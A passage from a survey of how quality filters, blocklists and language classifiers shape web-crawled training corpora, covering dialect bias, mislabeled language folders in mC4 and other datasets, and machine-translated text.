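(frequency of the word in vocabulary k) × (other words in the tweet assigned to k + 10 × group k's share of the user's neighbourhoods).

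The census data therefore carry as much weight as ten words, which is about the average length of a tweet in the collection. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood starts with a high score for African American English, which its words can then raise or lower.

The result matched what linguists already knew. Earlier research had linked 31 spellings, such as "talmbout" for "talking about", to African American pronunciation, and 30 of them were more common in the African American vocabulary than in the others. Users who scored high for African American English used the habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", about 12 times as often in their tweets as users who scored high for white-aligned English.

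The 32% removal rate for Hispanic-aligned English is less reliable than the 42% rate for African American English. Spanish words ended up mainly in the Asian vocabulary, along with other foreign words. Blodgett and colleagues were so unsure what the Hispanic and Asian vocabularies had captured that they limited the rest of their analysis to the other two.

Web pages are harder to classify by dialect than tweets. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) explains that a tweet can get a high score because of its neighbourhood or its words. A web page has no known neighbourhood, so it can be scored only on its words, some of which indicate a topic rather than a dialect.

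To check the classifier, Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English who had studied linguistics to read 1,054 texts from C4 to which it had given a high probability of being in the dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts with a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23.0% of those above 90%. With a reliable classifier, the second figure would be much higher than the first. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne, and one was a Bible passage in Hawaiian Creole.

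Of the texts in the finished C4 that contained genuine features of the dialect, the annotators judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these seemed to be machine-generated, and others came from companies that imitate the dialect on social media.

The evidence is good that the blocklist removes African American English disproportionately, but the exact rate is uncertain. The blocklist includes a reclaimed slur that is common in rap lyrics, and the same word would raise a page's score for African American English. Some of the pages counted in the 42% may therefore be lyrics or spam, and the rate for everyday writing could be quite different. But Deas and colleagues also used a second tool, which detects grammar instead of vocabulary, and found that the blocklist made all 17 of the constructions they looked for less frequent. One of the most affected was the omission of "is",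 as in "he running".

### Filters that learn from examples

A blocklist is crude, so many developers also use a quality filter trained on examples of text they consider good. These filters can remove far more than a blocklist. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filters meant to reduce harm by measuring the share of mentions of named people, places and organisations that each removed from a sample. C4's blocklist removed between 1% and 4.2%, while filters that compare documents with reference texts removed between 11.2% and 44.6%.

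The best-studied example is the filter for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI did not publish the filter, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the description. They trained a simple classifier on 240 million words of supposedly good text, in equal parts from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended, and 240 million words of random text from Common Crawl. The classifier learned which words and phrases distinguish the two. It uses them to estimate the probability that a new document belongs with the good text, but it does not measure whether the document is true or well written.

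The researchers tried the filter on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high school newspapers. Unlike most web pages, these articles come from a known location, so the researchers could link them to census data. School newspapers also have similar purposes and readers, which makes differences between them easier to interpret.

Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. With the other factors held constant, a school's average score was 1 percentage point higher if local home values were doubled, if the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher, or if the share of people in urban areas was 14 points higher. These advantages often occur together, so the combined difference can be larger. The estimates imply that a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in an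 entirely rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location doesn't predict its score well.

Subject and style mattered much more. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, and doubling its length raised it by 9. A home cook's short, chatty posts would therefore score low for subject, style and length.

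Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources got similar scores. For essays from an English exam, the filter's score varied far more with the question the student answered than with the examiner's mark. Among books, the filter scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

High school newspapers are a narrow sample from one country, and GPT-3's filter is only one design. Lucy and colleagues tested more cases by running ten filters on a random page from each of their 10.3 million websites. Some filters assessed quality and others identified English. For most filters, they simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so any group that lost well over 10% of its pages was at a disadvantage.

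A rebuilt version of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% from estate agents' sites, but ranked 38% of foreign correspondents' pages in the top tenth. A filter trained on Wikipedia alone gave high scores to the sites of sopranos and composers, and removed about 20% of the pages of people who introduced themselves as "mama" or "momma". All the learned quality filters gave slightly lower scores to pages from people in less prestigious occupations. Topic explains much of this, because the reference texts contain a lot about news and music and little about plumbing inspections.

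The filters generally favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite because organisations can pay for editors. The expected link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores was also not significant.

The clearest geographic effect came from the filters that check whether a page is in English. One of these, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. East Asian sites often sell industrial equipment, and product lists get low scores everywhere, but Asian pages were still at a disadvantage after the researchers controlled for topic. Some contained the names of local people and places, which can lower a classifier's confidence that the text is English. Others repeated the text in Chinese or another language. C4 requires 99% confidence that a page is in English, so bilingual pages can easily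 fail.

### Filters for educational value

Many developers now filter for educational text. To make FineWeb-Edu, a selection from FineWeb, Hugging Face used a large language model to score a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a much smaller classifier to predict those scores, because running the large model on billions of pages would cost too much. It left out pages that scored below 3.

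FineWeb-Edu has less African American English than any other corpus that Deas and colleagues examined. A dialect classifier found it in 0.0009% of documents, compared with about 0.03% in a sample of FineWeb and 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered. The classifier's errors affect all these figures, but its error rates would have to differ greatly between corpora to explain the thirtyfold difference between FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white-aligned English. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia.

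Filtering for education only partly rewards content over style, although one reason to do it is that it should. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on which of three classifiers they used, between 5% and 7% of the pages that would have failed now passed. Our pie recipe might also pass if someone rewrote it as an encyclopedia entry on pumpkin pie, even though it would teach no more about baking than before.

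They traced part of the problem to the large model that supplies the original scores. Human annotators who followed the same instructions scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the model did. The scores of these pages had changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a similar problem. A classifier trained on one set of supposedly good documents learned to judge pages partly by their length. Giving it longer examples of good text did not help, and the bias went away only when the good and bad examples had similar lengths.

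### One standard of quality for a hundred languages

Corpus makers have now extended these filters beyond English, with good reason. According to *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), the rules behind FineWeb-2 produce uneven results. The Lithuanian documents that passed had a much higher average educational value than those in other languages, and the scores of accepted and rejected documents overlapped considerably.

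Researchers can't simply use an English classifier on another language. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu's classifier did much worse on Portuguese, so the researchers trained a new classifier on 120,000 Portuguese pages scored by a language model. For Arabic, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 100,000 scored pages. It kept fewer words than a simpler filter (136.9 billion versus 170.6 billion) but led to a more accurate model. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) also found that educational filtering improved a model.

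These projects adapt the classifier to the language, but not necessarily its definition of quality. The Arabic project used FineWeb-Edu's original scoring instructions and an Arabic translation of them, so Arabic pages have to meet a standard first written for English pages.

Building a new classifier for each language is impractical for the smallest ones, so researchers have tried using a single classifier for many languages. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that a classifier trained on several languages produced better Chinese and Spanish models than classifiers trained on one language. The researchers couldn't tell whether the classifier had learned something general about good writing or only formatting features that the examples shared.

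Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, applied the English standard to other languages more directly. They translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with English classifiers, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original pages. They kept the top-scoring 10% of documents in each language. The network's scores generally agreed with those of large language models, even in languages outside its training set.

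Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that the adaptation adds no regional or cultural bias of its own, provided that the English classifier has none. On INCLUDE, a set of exam questions from many countries, their largest model scored 38.2% with the educational filter and 38.0% without any learned filter. On CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures, it scored 61.6% with the educational filter, 61.4% with a filter trained on good text in many languages, and 59.3% with a classifier trained only on English pages.

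These results are reassuring about translation but less so about filtering. The CulturalBench results compare one learned filter with another and include no model that had the same extra training on unfiltered text, so they can't show whether all the filters remove the same local content. INCLUDE does have an unfiltered comparison, but it uses exam questions, which educational text should help with. The scores for individual countries are too noisy to settle the question. For example, the French score fell from 64.3% to 57.1%, but the percentages suggest that the French part has only 14 questions, in which case the difference is one question.

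Keeping only a tenth of the documents in each language also harms small languages more. English still has plenty of text, but a language with 10,000 documents is left with 1,000, and a developer who wants the model to learn it must either repeat those documents more often or train the model on less text in that language.

### What do the filters achieve, and what would gentler ones cost?

The main argument for quality filters is that they produce better models from less text. The educational filter raised the average score of Sabolčec and colleagues' smallest models on nine tests from 38.5% to 41.4%. Their largest model gained much less, from 52.9% to 53.2%, but they applied the filter only in the last stage of its training.

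Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of the same size on differently filtered text to separate the effects of quality and toxicity filters. Removing low-quality text improved performance on most tasks, despite leaving less to learn from, but also made the models produce more toxic text. When toxic text was removed, the models produced less of it but did worse at answering questions on a range of subjects.

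Toxicity is different from low quality. Novels can contain insults, sex and violence and still be well written. In the data that Longpre and colleagues studied, books were among the best and most toxic text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* similarly found that quality filters leave most toxic text in place, so a developer who wants a capable and polite model needs more than one filter.

A more lenient policy on obscenity would let in more unwanted text. Without its blocklist, C4 would contain millions more documents from largely sexual clusters. Deas and colleagues also found that, among texts classified as African American English, the blocklist had removed many that their annotators considered inappropriate for a model to produce or likely to reinforce stereotypes. But the annotators also considered 28.9% of the remaining texts inappropriate and said that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. They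 hardly agreed with one another on either question, so these figures are rough.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists. The obvious replacement is a classifier that takes account of context. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective, which gives each document a toxicity score from 0 to 1, so a developer can set a high cut-off to remove only the highest-scoring pages. Toxicity classifiers are more accurate than word lists, but they still have the dialect problem, because they were among the 13 filters that gave lower scores to African American English.

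Milder filtering may reduce quality less than the usual cut-offs suggest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that classifiers improve models by removing bad text, and that the text they keep doesn't much resemble the good examples. If so, a developer could remove the worst pages and be less strict about those of middling quality. The best share to keep also depends on the computing power available for training, so there is no reason to treat keeping 10% as a standard.

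More text from a group doesn't always serve its members. Some people would rather not have their writing in a training corpus. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Those users still need a model that understands their dialect, which it can't learn from text that a filter has removed. It makes more sense to keep the text and control the model's replies afterwards, but the tools for controlling replies have similar faults. Stranisci and colleagues tested three guardrails, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs for harmful content, and all three flagged mentions of transgender people about one and a half times as often as mentions of cisgender people.

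## Is the text in the language its label names?

Classifiers assign the language labels in web-crawled corpora, and corpus makers rarely ask someone who reads the language to check them. The labels are much less reliable for some languages than for English. When volunteers read samples of mC4, they found that about 1% of the text labelled English was in another language, compared with 58% of the text labelled Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique.

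Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, organised this audit, the one with 51 volunteers that Dodge and colleagues mention. The volunteers examined 205 corpora, each with one language or language pair from one of five datasets. (The paper's introduction gives the number as 230, but the results for the five datasets add up to 205.)

mC4 and OSCAR contain ordinary text in one language at a time. The other three datasets, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, contain parallel text, in which each sentence comes with its supposed translation. Developers use parallel text mainly to train translation software.

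### What the volunteers found

For each corpus, one person read a random sample of 100 lines, or all the lines if there were fewer, and gave each line a code:

- C: correct. Subcodes separated natural sentences from short phrases and from boilerplate, such as a line with only a reference number.
- X: a wrong translation, although both sentences are in the right languages. This code applies only to parallel text.
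- WL: wrong language.
- NL: not language, such as a string of broken characters.

In 87 of the 205 corpora, less than half of the sample was correct. In 15, none of it was.

| Dataset | Corpora checked | Correct, all languages equal | Correct, weighted by size | Less than half correct | None correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29.3% | 53.5% | 44 | 7 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76.1% | 83.0% | 4 | 0 |
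| WikiMatrix | 20 | 23.7% | 50.6% | 19 | 1 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87.2% | 98.7% | 11 | 7 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72.4% | 92.7% | 9 | 0 |

Many of these failures have little to do with the language label. Across all five datasets, only 8 corpora were mostly in the wrong language, while 21 were mostly not language. In WikiMatrix, an average of 68% of the pairs were in the right languages but were not translations of each other, and only 6% were in the wrong language. Of the 87 corpora that were less than half correct, 67 came from the three parallel datasets. The other 20 were among the 99 corpora from OSCAR and mC4, which developers use for pretraining.

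The 15 corpora with nothing correct also vary widely in size. Nine had fewer than 100 sentences, and two of those had just one. But CCAligned's corpus of Arabic in Latin letters had 5.6 million sentence pairs, and 96% of the sample was not language. A sample of 100 lines can't rule out correct pairs among the rest, but if more than about 3% were correct, the volunteer would probably have found at least one.

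The figures for single corpora are rough, partly because some volunteers did not know the language they were checking. These volunteers used dictionaries, searched the web for the sentence, and looked for clues on the page it came from. Kreutzer and colleagues had some samples checked twice, once by someone who knew the language and once by someone who did not. The two agreed on whether a line was correct 79% of the time in CCAligned and chose the same code 98% of the time in OSCAR. Volunteers were also told to be generous and accept a line if most of it was in the right language, so the true quality may be lower.

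Two audits got similar results for Lombard, a language of northern Italy. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026) reports that Kreutzer and colleagues found 12% of WikiMatrix's Lombard sentence pairs usable, and that Ramponi found 12.8% of the Lombard text correct in samples from three of the same datasets.

### How an average hid the problem

The two percentages for each dataset in the table come from the same lines. They differ only in how much each language counts. If c is the share of correct sentences in a language and s is the number of sentences in its folder, then for n languages

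macro-average = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

micro-average = (s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

Suppose mC4 had only its English and Shona folders. The English sample was 93.9% correct and the Shona sample 36.6%, so the macro-average would be 65.3%. But the English folder has 3.1 billion sentences and the Shona folder 326,000, so English would count about 9,400 times as much in the micro-average, which would be 93.9%.

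The same thing happens across all 48 folders, where the macro-average is 72.4% and the micro-average is 92.7%. English makes up 36% of the sentences in mC4, and the eight largest languages more than 63%, so a random sample of sentences would be mostly good text in large European languages.

Corpus makers' own tests also covered only a few languages, and Shona was not among them. For CCAligned, people checked document pairs in six languages to see whether they matched, and the makers reported a precision of over 90%. OSCAR's makers tested the corpus by training models in five languages, including Danish and Finnish.

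Developers sample small languages more heavily than their share of the corpus, so neither average exactly describes the text a model is trained on. In the formula that Xue and colleagues used for mT5, an exponent of 1 corresponds to the micro-average and 0 to the macro-average. They chose 0.3, so the share of correct text in mT5's training was probably between the two. The macro-average is also only approximate for mC4 as a whole, because the volunteers checked fewer than half of its folders and deliberately included the smallest.

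### Which languages the classifier confused

On average, 16.0% of the sentences in mC4's language folders were in the wrong language and 11.4% were not language at all. OSCAR's figures were 6.3% and 6.5%. OSCAR's classifier labels each line separately, which may be why it did better. mC4's classifier labels whole pages, so any English menus and comments on a page mainly in another language are labeled as that language too.

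Four of mC4's nine worst folders are meant to hold Bulgarian, Japanese, Russian and Chinese written in Latin letters. People seldom write whole pages this way, so most of the text the classifier put in these folders was something else. The folder for Japanese in Latin letters contained Spanish, French, English and Portuguese.

The other five are Shona, Hawaiian, Corsican, Luxembourgish and Marathi. Much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda, a related language and the main one spoken in Rwanda. mC4's classifier, cld3, had no label for Kinyarwanda, so it assigned the nearest label it had. Much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, an unrelated language of Ghana. In the Luxembourgish folder, three-quarters of the sample was not language.

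Small folders tended to be worse, but size did not reliably predict quality. Yoruba has the smallest folder in mC4, yet 84.7% of its sample was correct, and most of the rest was in other languages. Marathi has tens of millions of speakers and 7.8 million sentences in mC4, but only 40% of its sample was correct.

A classifier can also put a small language's text in a large language's folder. *ConLID* (2025) tested a classifier on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that most of its errors were texts mislabelled as a high-resource language. A few thousand misplaced pages make little difference to an English or Spanish folder, but they may be a large share of the smaller language's online text. An audit of the smaller language's folder can't detect this loss because the missing pages are in another folder.

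### When the label itself is wrong

Sometimes the classifier is right but the code on the folder names a different language, or none. OSCAR uses the code "als", which officially means Tosk Albanian, for Alemannic, a group of German dialects. It inherited the mistake from Wikipedia. CCAligned's makers wanted two-letter codes for every language and invented "qa" for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

Kreutzer and colleagues found 83 nonstandard language codes, 70 of them in JW300, a dataset from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses that they added for this part of the audit. Of JW300's 417 codes, 48 were for sign languages, but the text under them was in ordinary written languages, mostly English or Spanish. The supposed translations between English and Zambian Sign Language were English sentences paired with copies of themselves. This probably happened because the pages contained videos with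 sign language interpreters.

Another 59 codes overlap with others. WikiMatrix has separate corpora for Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian, and one for Serbo-Croatian, which officially includes all three. A developer who wants Bosnian text can't tell from the codes how much of it is in the Serbo-Croatian corpus. These errors are much easier to fix than a bad classifier, but until someone fixes them, any count of a dataset's languages is unreliable.

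### Why accurate classifiers produce bad folders

A classifier can do well in tests and still fill a folder with pages in the wrong language. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, 10,000 of them in a rare language. If a classifier finds all 10,000 but also wrongly accepts 0.1% of the other pages, which is about a million, only about 1% of the pages in the folder will be in the right language.

Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the general formula:

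share correct = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f),

where x is the share of all pages that are in the language, r is the share of those pages that the classifier finds, and f is the share of other pages that it wrongly accepts. In this example, x is 0.00001, r is 1 and f is 0.001. For even half of the folder to be correct, f would have to fall to 0.00001, or one mistake per 100,000 pages.

Ordinary tests don't reveal this, because they contain similar amounts of text in each language. If a test had 1,000 pages in the rare language and 1,000 in other languages, the same classifier would make about one mistake, and 99.9% of the pages it accepted would be right.

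An error rate of 0.1% is realistic. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports that average across 76 widely supported languages for GlotLID, the classifier behind FineWeb-2, and an average of 1.4% for cld3. Corpus makers can lower these rates by discarding pages with low confidence scores, but then they also lose pages that are in the labelled language.

Caswell and colleagues at Google saw the effect in a real crawl. They ran a 224-language classifier, which had a median F1 score of 96.8% in tests, on about 100 billion pages. (F1 combines the share of text given a language's label that is in that language with the share of text in that language that the classifier finds.) They also removed sentences whose label disagreed with that of the rest of the page. People then read samples of the remaining text in some of the smaller languages. In the median language, only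 5.5% of the sentences were in the language on the label.

Mislabeled pages have a few typical causes. English is so common and so similar to Nigerian Pidgin that even a low error rate on English pages leaves the Pidgin folder mostly English. Most of the "Uyghur" text was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because the classifier had been trained on those languages only in Cyrillic. Half of the "Oromo" text was English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times, because the letter sequences in "essay" are common in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. Only 16% of the "Cherokee" text was Cherokee, even though the language has its own script, because people use Cherokee letters to decorate English text.

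### Why filtering afterwards loses good text

The obvious remedy is to run a better filter on the finished folder. Caswell and colleagues tried three:

- A word list that keeps a sentence only if at least 20% of its words are known words of the language. The median share of correct sentences rose from 5.5% to 52.5%.
- A short list of words that are common in the language and rare elsewhere. A sentence needs at least one, such as "wetin" for Nigerian Pidgin. The median rose to 47.5%.
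- A larger neural classifier that had also trained on the noisy web text. The median rose to 71.2%.

No filter was best for every language. The neural classifier raised the figure for Bhojpuri, a relative of Hindi, from 4% to 83%, while the word lists did not improve it. For Oromo, the word lists reached about 80% and the neural classifier only 33%.

Filters like these can discard far more good text from a noisy corpus than their test results suggest. In the median language, the neural classifier accepted 98.7% of the correct sentences in a test set. But when Kreutzer and colleagues applied a similar classifier to the worst corpora in CCAligned, it removed 77.5% of the good text and raised the median share of correct pairs only from 13.8% to 43.9%. Lingala went from 8% to 80% correct and Oromo from 2% to 33%, but each lost half of its good sentences. Each started with about 22,000 sentences,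 and filtering left about 3,000 in Lingala and 1,000 in Oromo, which is probably too few to train a model.

Part of the difference is that both sentences in a CCAligned pair had to pass. Test sentences are also cleaner than web text. A genuine Oromo sentence from the web may be short or full of names and English words, which lowers a classifier's confidence score. The English sentences in an Oromo folder are there because a classifier already labelled them as Oromo. A cut-off strict enough to remove them also removes many genuine Oromo sentences.

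Suppose that a second filter removes 99% of the million pages mislabeled as the rare language, but also half of the 10,000 correctly labeled ones. That leaves 10,000 mislabeled pages and 5,000 correct ones, so two-thirds of the remaining pages are still mislabeled.

For FineWeb-2, Penedo and colleagues tried to limit such losses. They listed distinctive words for each language and estimated contamination as the share of documents that contained none of them. In some small languages' folders, more than 90% of the text came from a larger related language. About a third of some 1,900 languages had contamination above 10%, and the researchers filtered only those. They also found the lists too strict for some languages, such as English-based pidgins, so they kept a rejected document if its web address contained the language's name or code, or a related country domain. The filter could still remove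 genuine pages without such an address, such as those on an ordinary .com domain. In a manual check of three languages, precision improved by almost 30% in some cases.

### Representation washing

Kreutzer and colleagues warn of "representation washing". When a dataset includes many small languages, people may feel that those languages are making progress even if the text is useless. Someone who might have collected Shona text may work on something else because Shona already seems to have a corpus. If a model trained on the bad Shona text performs poorly, people may also conclude that Shona is unusually hard for a model to learn.

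Kreutzer and colleagues advise researchers not to release a corpus with almost no text in the right language. This makes sense for 5.6 million lines of junk under an Arabic label, but it would be a mistake to apply it to every noisy folder, because a few thousand good pages may be most of what a developer can get in a small language. For folders with some good text, they suggest publishing a quality score for each language and a list of known problems. Scanning 100 sentences is often enough to find serious problems, and it took their volunteers between two minutes and two hours, depending on the language and the text.

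### Does cleaner text make a better model?

The best evidence that low-quality text may do less harm than these audits suggest is a study of Basque, *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022). Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues built a corpus called EusCrawl by choosing 33 websites with good Basque text, mostly news sites, and writing software to extract the text from each. Native speakers then rated 100 documents from each of EusCrawl, mC4 and CC100 (another corpus filtered from Common Crawl) without knowing which corpus a document came from.

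The researchers also trained a model of the same design on each corpus and one on the Basque Wikipedia. They tested the models on five tasks: identifying an article's topic, the sentiment of a text, a writer's stance on vaccines, the names in a text, and the passage that answers a question.

| Training text | Tokens | Documents rated high quality | Average score on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EusCrawl | 423 million | 66% | 66.5 |
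| CC100 | 416 million | under 33% | 67.9 |
| mC4 | 1,004 million | under 33% | 67.2 |
| Wikipedia | 66 million | not rated | 58.9 |

Native speakers clearly preferred EusCrawl, but the model trained on it did no better than the models trained on the two web crawls. The small differences between the three averages mean little, because scores on some tasks varied by several points when the researchers repeated the last stage of training. The model trained on Wikipedia did much worse than the other three on every task, and Artetxe and colleagues conclude that the size and range of a corpus matter more than its quality.

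The range of subjects better explains why the web crawls did as well as EusCrawl than the amount of good text does. EusCrawl contains mostly news, while the tests of sentiment and stance used tweets. The amount of good text could explain mC4's result, since a third of its billion tokens is more than two-thirds of EusCrawl's 423 million. But CC100 is about the same size as EusCrawl, had less than half its share of high-quality documents, and still got the highest average.

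Still, the result applies to a narrower problem than the one in the Shona folder. The most common complaints about the Basque web text were gaps, noise and empty content. mC4 also contained some text in other languages, but the study did not test a corpus in which most of the text was in the wrong language. None of the five tasks required a model to write Basque. A model trained on clumsy text may still be able to pick out the names in an article, but any article it writes may well be clumsy too. Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge that quality may matter more for writing.

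Kreutzer and colleagues have some evidence on that point from translation, which does require a model to write. They compared the audit's results with the performance in 21 languages of a translation model trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. They used rank correlation, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentence pairs, 0.66 with the amount of data, and 0.73 with their product, which estimates the number of correct pairs. This is consistent with the Basque study's finding that size matters more than cleanliness, but it suggests that cleanliness also helps. With only 21 languages, the exact figures are uncertain.

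### Are newer corpora better?

Some newer corpora address the causes of these errors. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) describe *GlotCC*, a corpus with 1,275 language–script labels. They used a version of GlotLID with more than 2,000 labels, so that fewer languages would be mistaken for related ones. For writing systems without reliable training text, they generated random strings of the characters and trained the classifier to label them "undetermined". They did something similar for six kinds of noise, including garbled PDFs and words with a space between every letter. They also removed pages on which at least 60% of the lines had a different label from the page as a whole.

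They then audited their own corpus, checking up to 20 pages in each of 653 randomly chosen languages. The macro-average was 93% correct and the median was 100%. The 93% is far better than mC4's macro-average of 72.4%. Both macro-averages count languages equally, so they are comparable in at least that respect.

But the 93% is probably too high, for several reasons. Kargaran and colleagues had no native speakers for most of the languages, so they relied on clues such as the web address, the language tag in a page's code and flags on the site. They left out languages whose text they couldn't identify, and these may have the worst errors. Many of the folders are also tiny, with 566 of the 1,275 containing fewer than ten pages and a median of two pages among those 566. The audit was still useful because it found ten languages that GlotLID had no label for, and GlotLID's makers plan to add them.

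HPLT, a European project that publishes text in many languages, has measured the share of text segments in each language's folder that a classifier identifies as that language. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) reports 94% for Russian and English, 86% for Czech and German, and 95% for Bengali and Hebrew, which have distinctive scripts. Mistakes that the classifier makes consistently don't show up in these figures, and some of the segments it didn't identify may be names or numbers. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) covers an earlier release, for which native or fluent speakers read 200 documents in most of the languages they checked. They recorded separately whether the text was in the right language and whether it looked unnatural. Kreutzer and colleagues had no code for unnatural text in the right language, and recommended adding one.

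The most thorough recent test of the classifiers is CommonLID, from Common Crawl and several partners. More than 80 annotators, most of them language technology researchers, marked the language of 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared eight classifiers on this text and on older test sets. GlotLID had an average F1 of 96.5% on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6% on CommonLID, counting only the languages it supports. CLD2, an older Google classifier, did best on CommonLID with 79.3%, but it supports only 68 of the languages.

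The drop from 96.5% to 68.6% doesn't measure exactly how much harder web text is, because the two test sets cover different languages. Every language in CommonLID also counts equally in the average, though some have thousands of lines and others have very few, including four with only one. Annotators often disagreed about whether a line was Standard Arabic, Egyptian Arabic or simply Arabic, so some of the answers counted as classifier errors are open to dispute.

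The test also makes the classifiers look better than they are. The researchers had to use existing classifiers, including GlotLID, to find text in rare languages, so the test contains few of the pages that every classifier misses. For the smallest languages there may be no fair test, because the only text available is often a translation of the Bible, and GlotLID was trained on it.

Large language models have not solved language identification, although the newest one in the comparison, GPT-5, is now more than a year old. On 76 widely supported languages, GPT-5 scored 91.8% and GlotLID scored 93.5%. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6% and GlotLID scored 90.6%. Some of GlotLID's lead probably comes from training on Bible texts like those in the test. A large model would also cost far more to run on billions of pages.

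Having a language model look for patterns of bad text is cheaper than having it label every page. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, tried this on the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb-2. Slovak closely resembles Czech, but FineWeb-2's makers had not applied their word-list filter to it because its estimated contamination was below 10%. An AI agent could search the corpus, read up to 300 documents, and write simple rules to flag suspicious ones. A native speaker then judged samples of the flagged documents. Each of the three runs cost less than $3, and the finished rules can scan the whole corpus in under a second because they use information already stored with each document.

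The agent found relatively little Czech. One rule for Czech text selected 0.12% of the documents, and the native speaker judged 53% of the sample to be bad. Another rule, for documents that mixed the two languages, selected 0.17%, of which 81% were bad. There may be more, since the researchers did not measure how many bad documents the rules missed. Giving the same model 300 documents that the classifier had labeled with low confidence uncovered more confirmed problems than any of the agent's runs, at less than half the cost.

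The biggest problem in the Slovak folder was 1.4 million machine-generated spam pages on a free hosting service. They make up 5.3% of the folder's documents and 12.3% of its words, and 38.7% of the documents in one snapshot from early 2023. Better language identification would not remove most of them, because the classifiers already label them as Slovak.

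## How much of the text was written by speakers of the language?

The author of a correctly labelled page may not speak its language. The Slovak spam pages, for example, are correctly labelled as Slovak, but no Slovak speaker wrote them.

Text that did not originate with a language's speakers gets into that language's part of a corpus in three main ways. Website owners run their pages through translation software, sometimes into dozens of languages at once, to attract more visitors. Churches and other institutions translate their own texts, usually with human translators and much more care. Templates and bots produce other pages by repeating the same sentences with a different place name, product or date. These sources can overlap, as when a hotel booking site uses software to translate one template into forty languages. Nobody seems to have measured all three together in a large corpus,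 but there are partial measurements of each.

### What translation adds to a corpus

Translation adds languages and words to a corpus, but the subjects, examples and assumptions are still those of the original. For example, a 500-word pumpkin pie recipe might describe what American families eat in late November. If software translates it into 30 languages, the corpus gains up to 30 languages and about 15,000 words, but no new information about the world.

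Even better translation software can carry over images that seem strange to speakers of the target language. The blog post *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes a translator, Victoria Livingstone, who once worked on a televised notice that began "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies". Rubber ducks are an iconic toy in the United States, but a colleague from Mexico City found the literal Spanish, "patitos de hule", bizarre as the central image. Livingstone remembers that they changed the ducks to "juguetes", or toys. When she gave the line to ChatGPT in 2025, it kept the ducks and returned a grammatical sentence that a language classifier would correctly label as Spanish.

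Human translators can adapt a text for its new readers, as these two did, and may choose texts that local people want. But a translation rarely adds a subject that the source does not mention. If a Hausa folder contained only translated American pages, a model could learn about weddings in Kano from it only if one of the original pages mentioned them.

### How much of the web is machine-translated?

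Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for machine translation by counting how many languages each sentence appeared in. A sentence with versions in many languages is more likely to be machine-translated, because few people would pay human translators to put an article into twenty languages, but software can do it for almost nothing.

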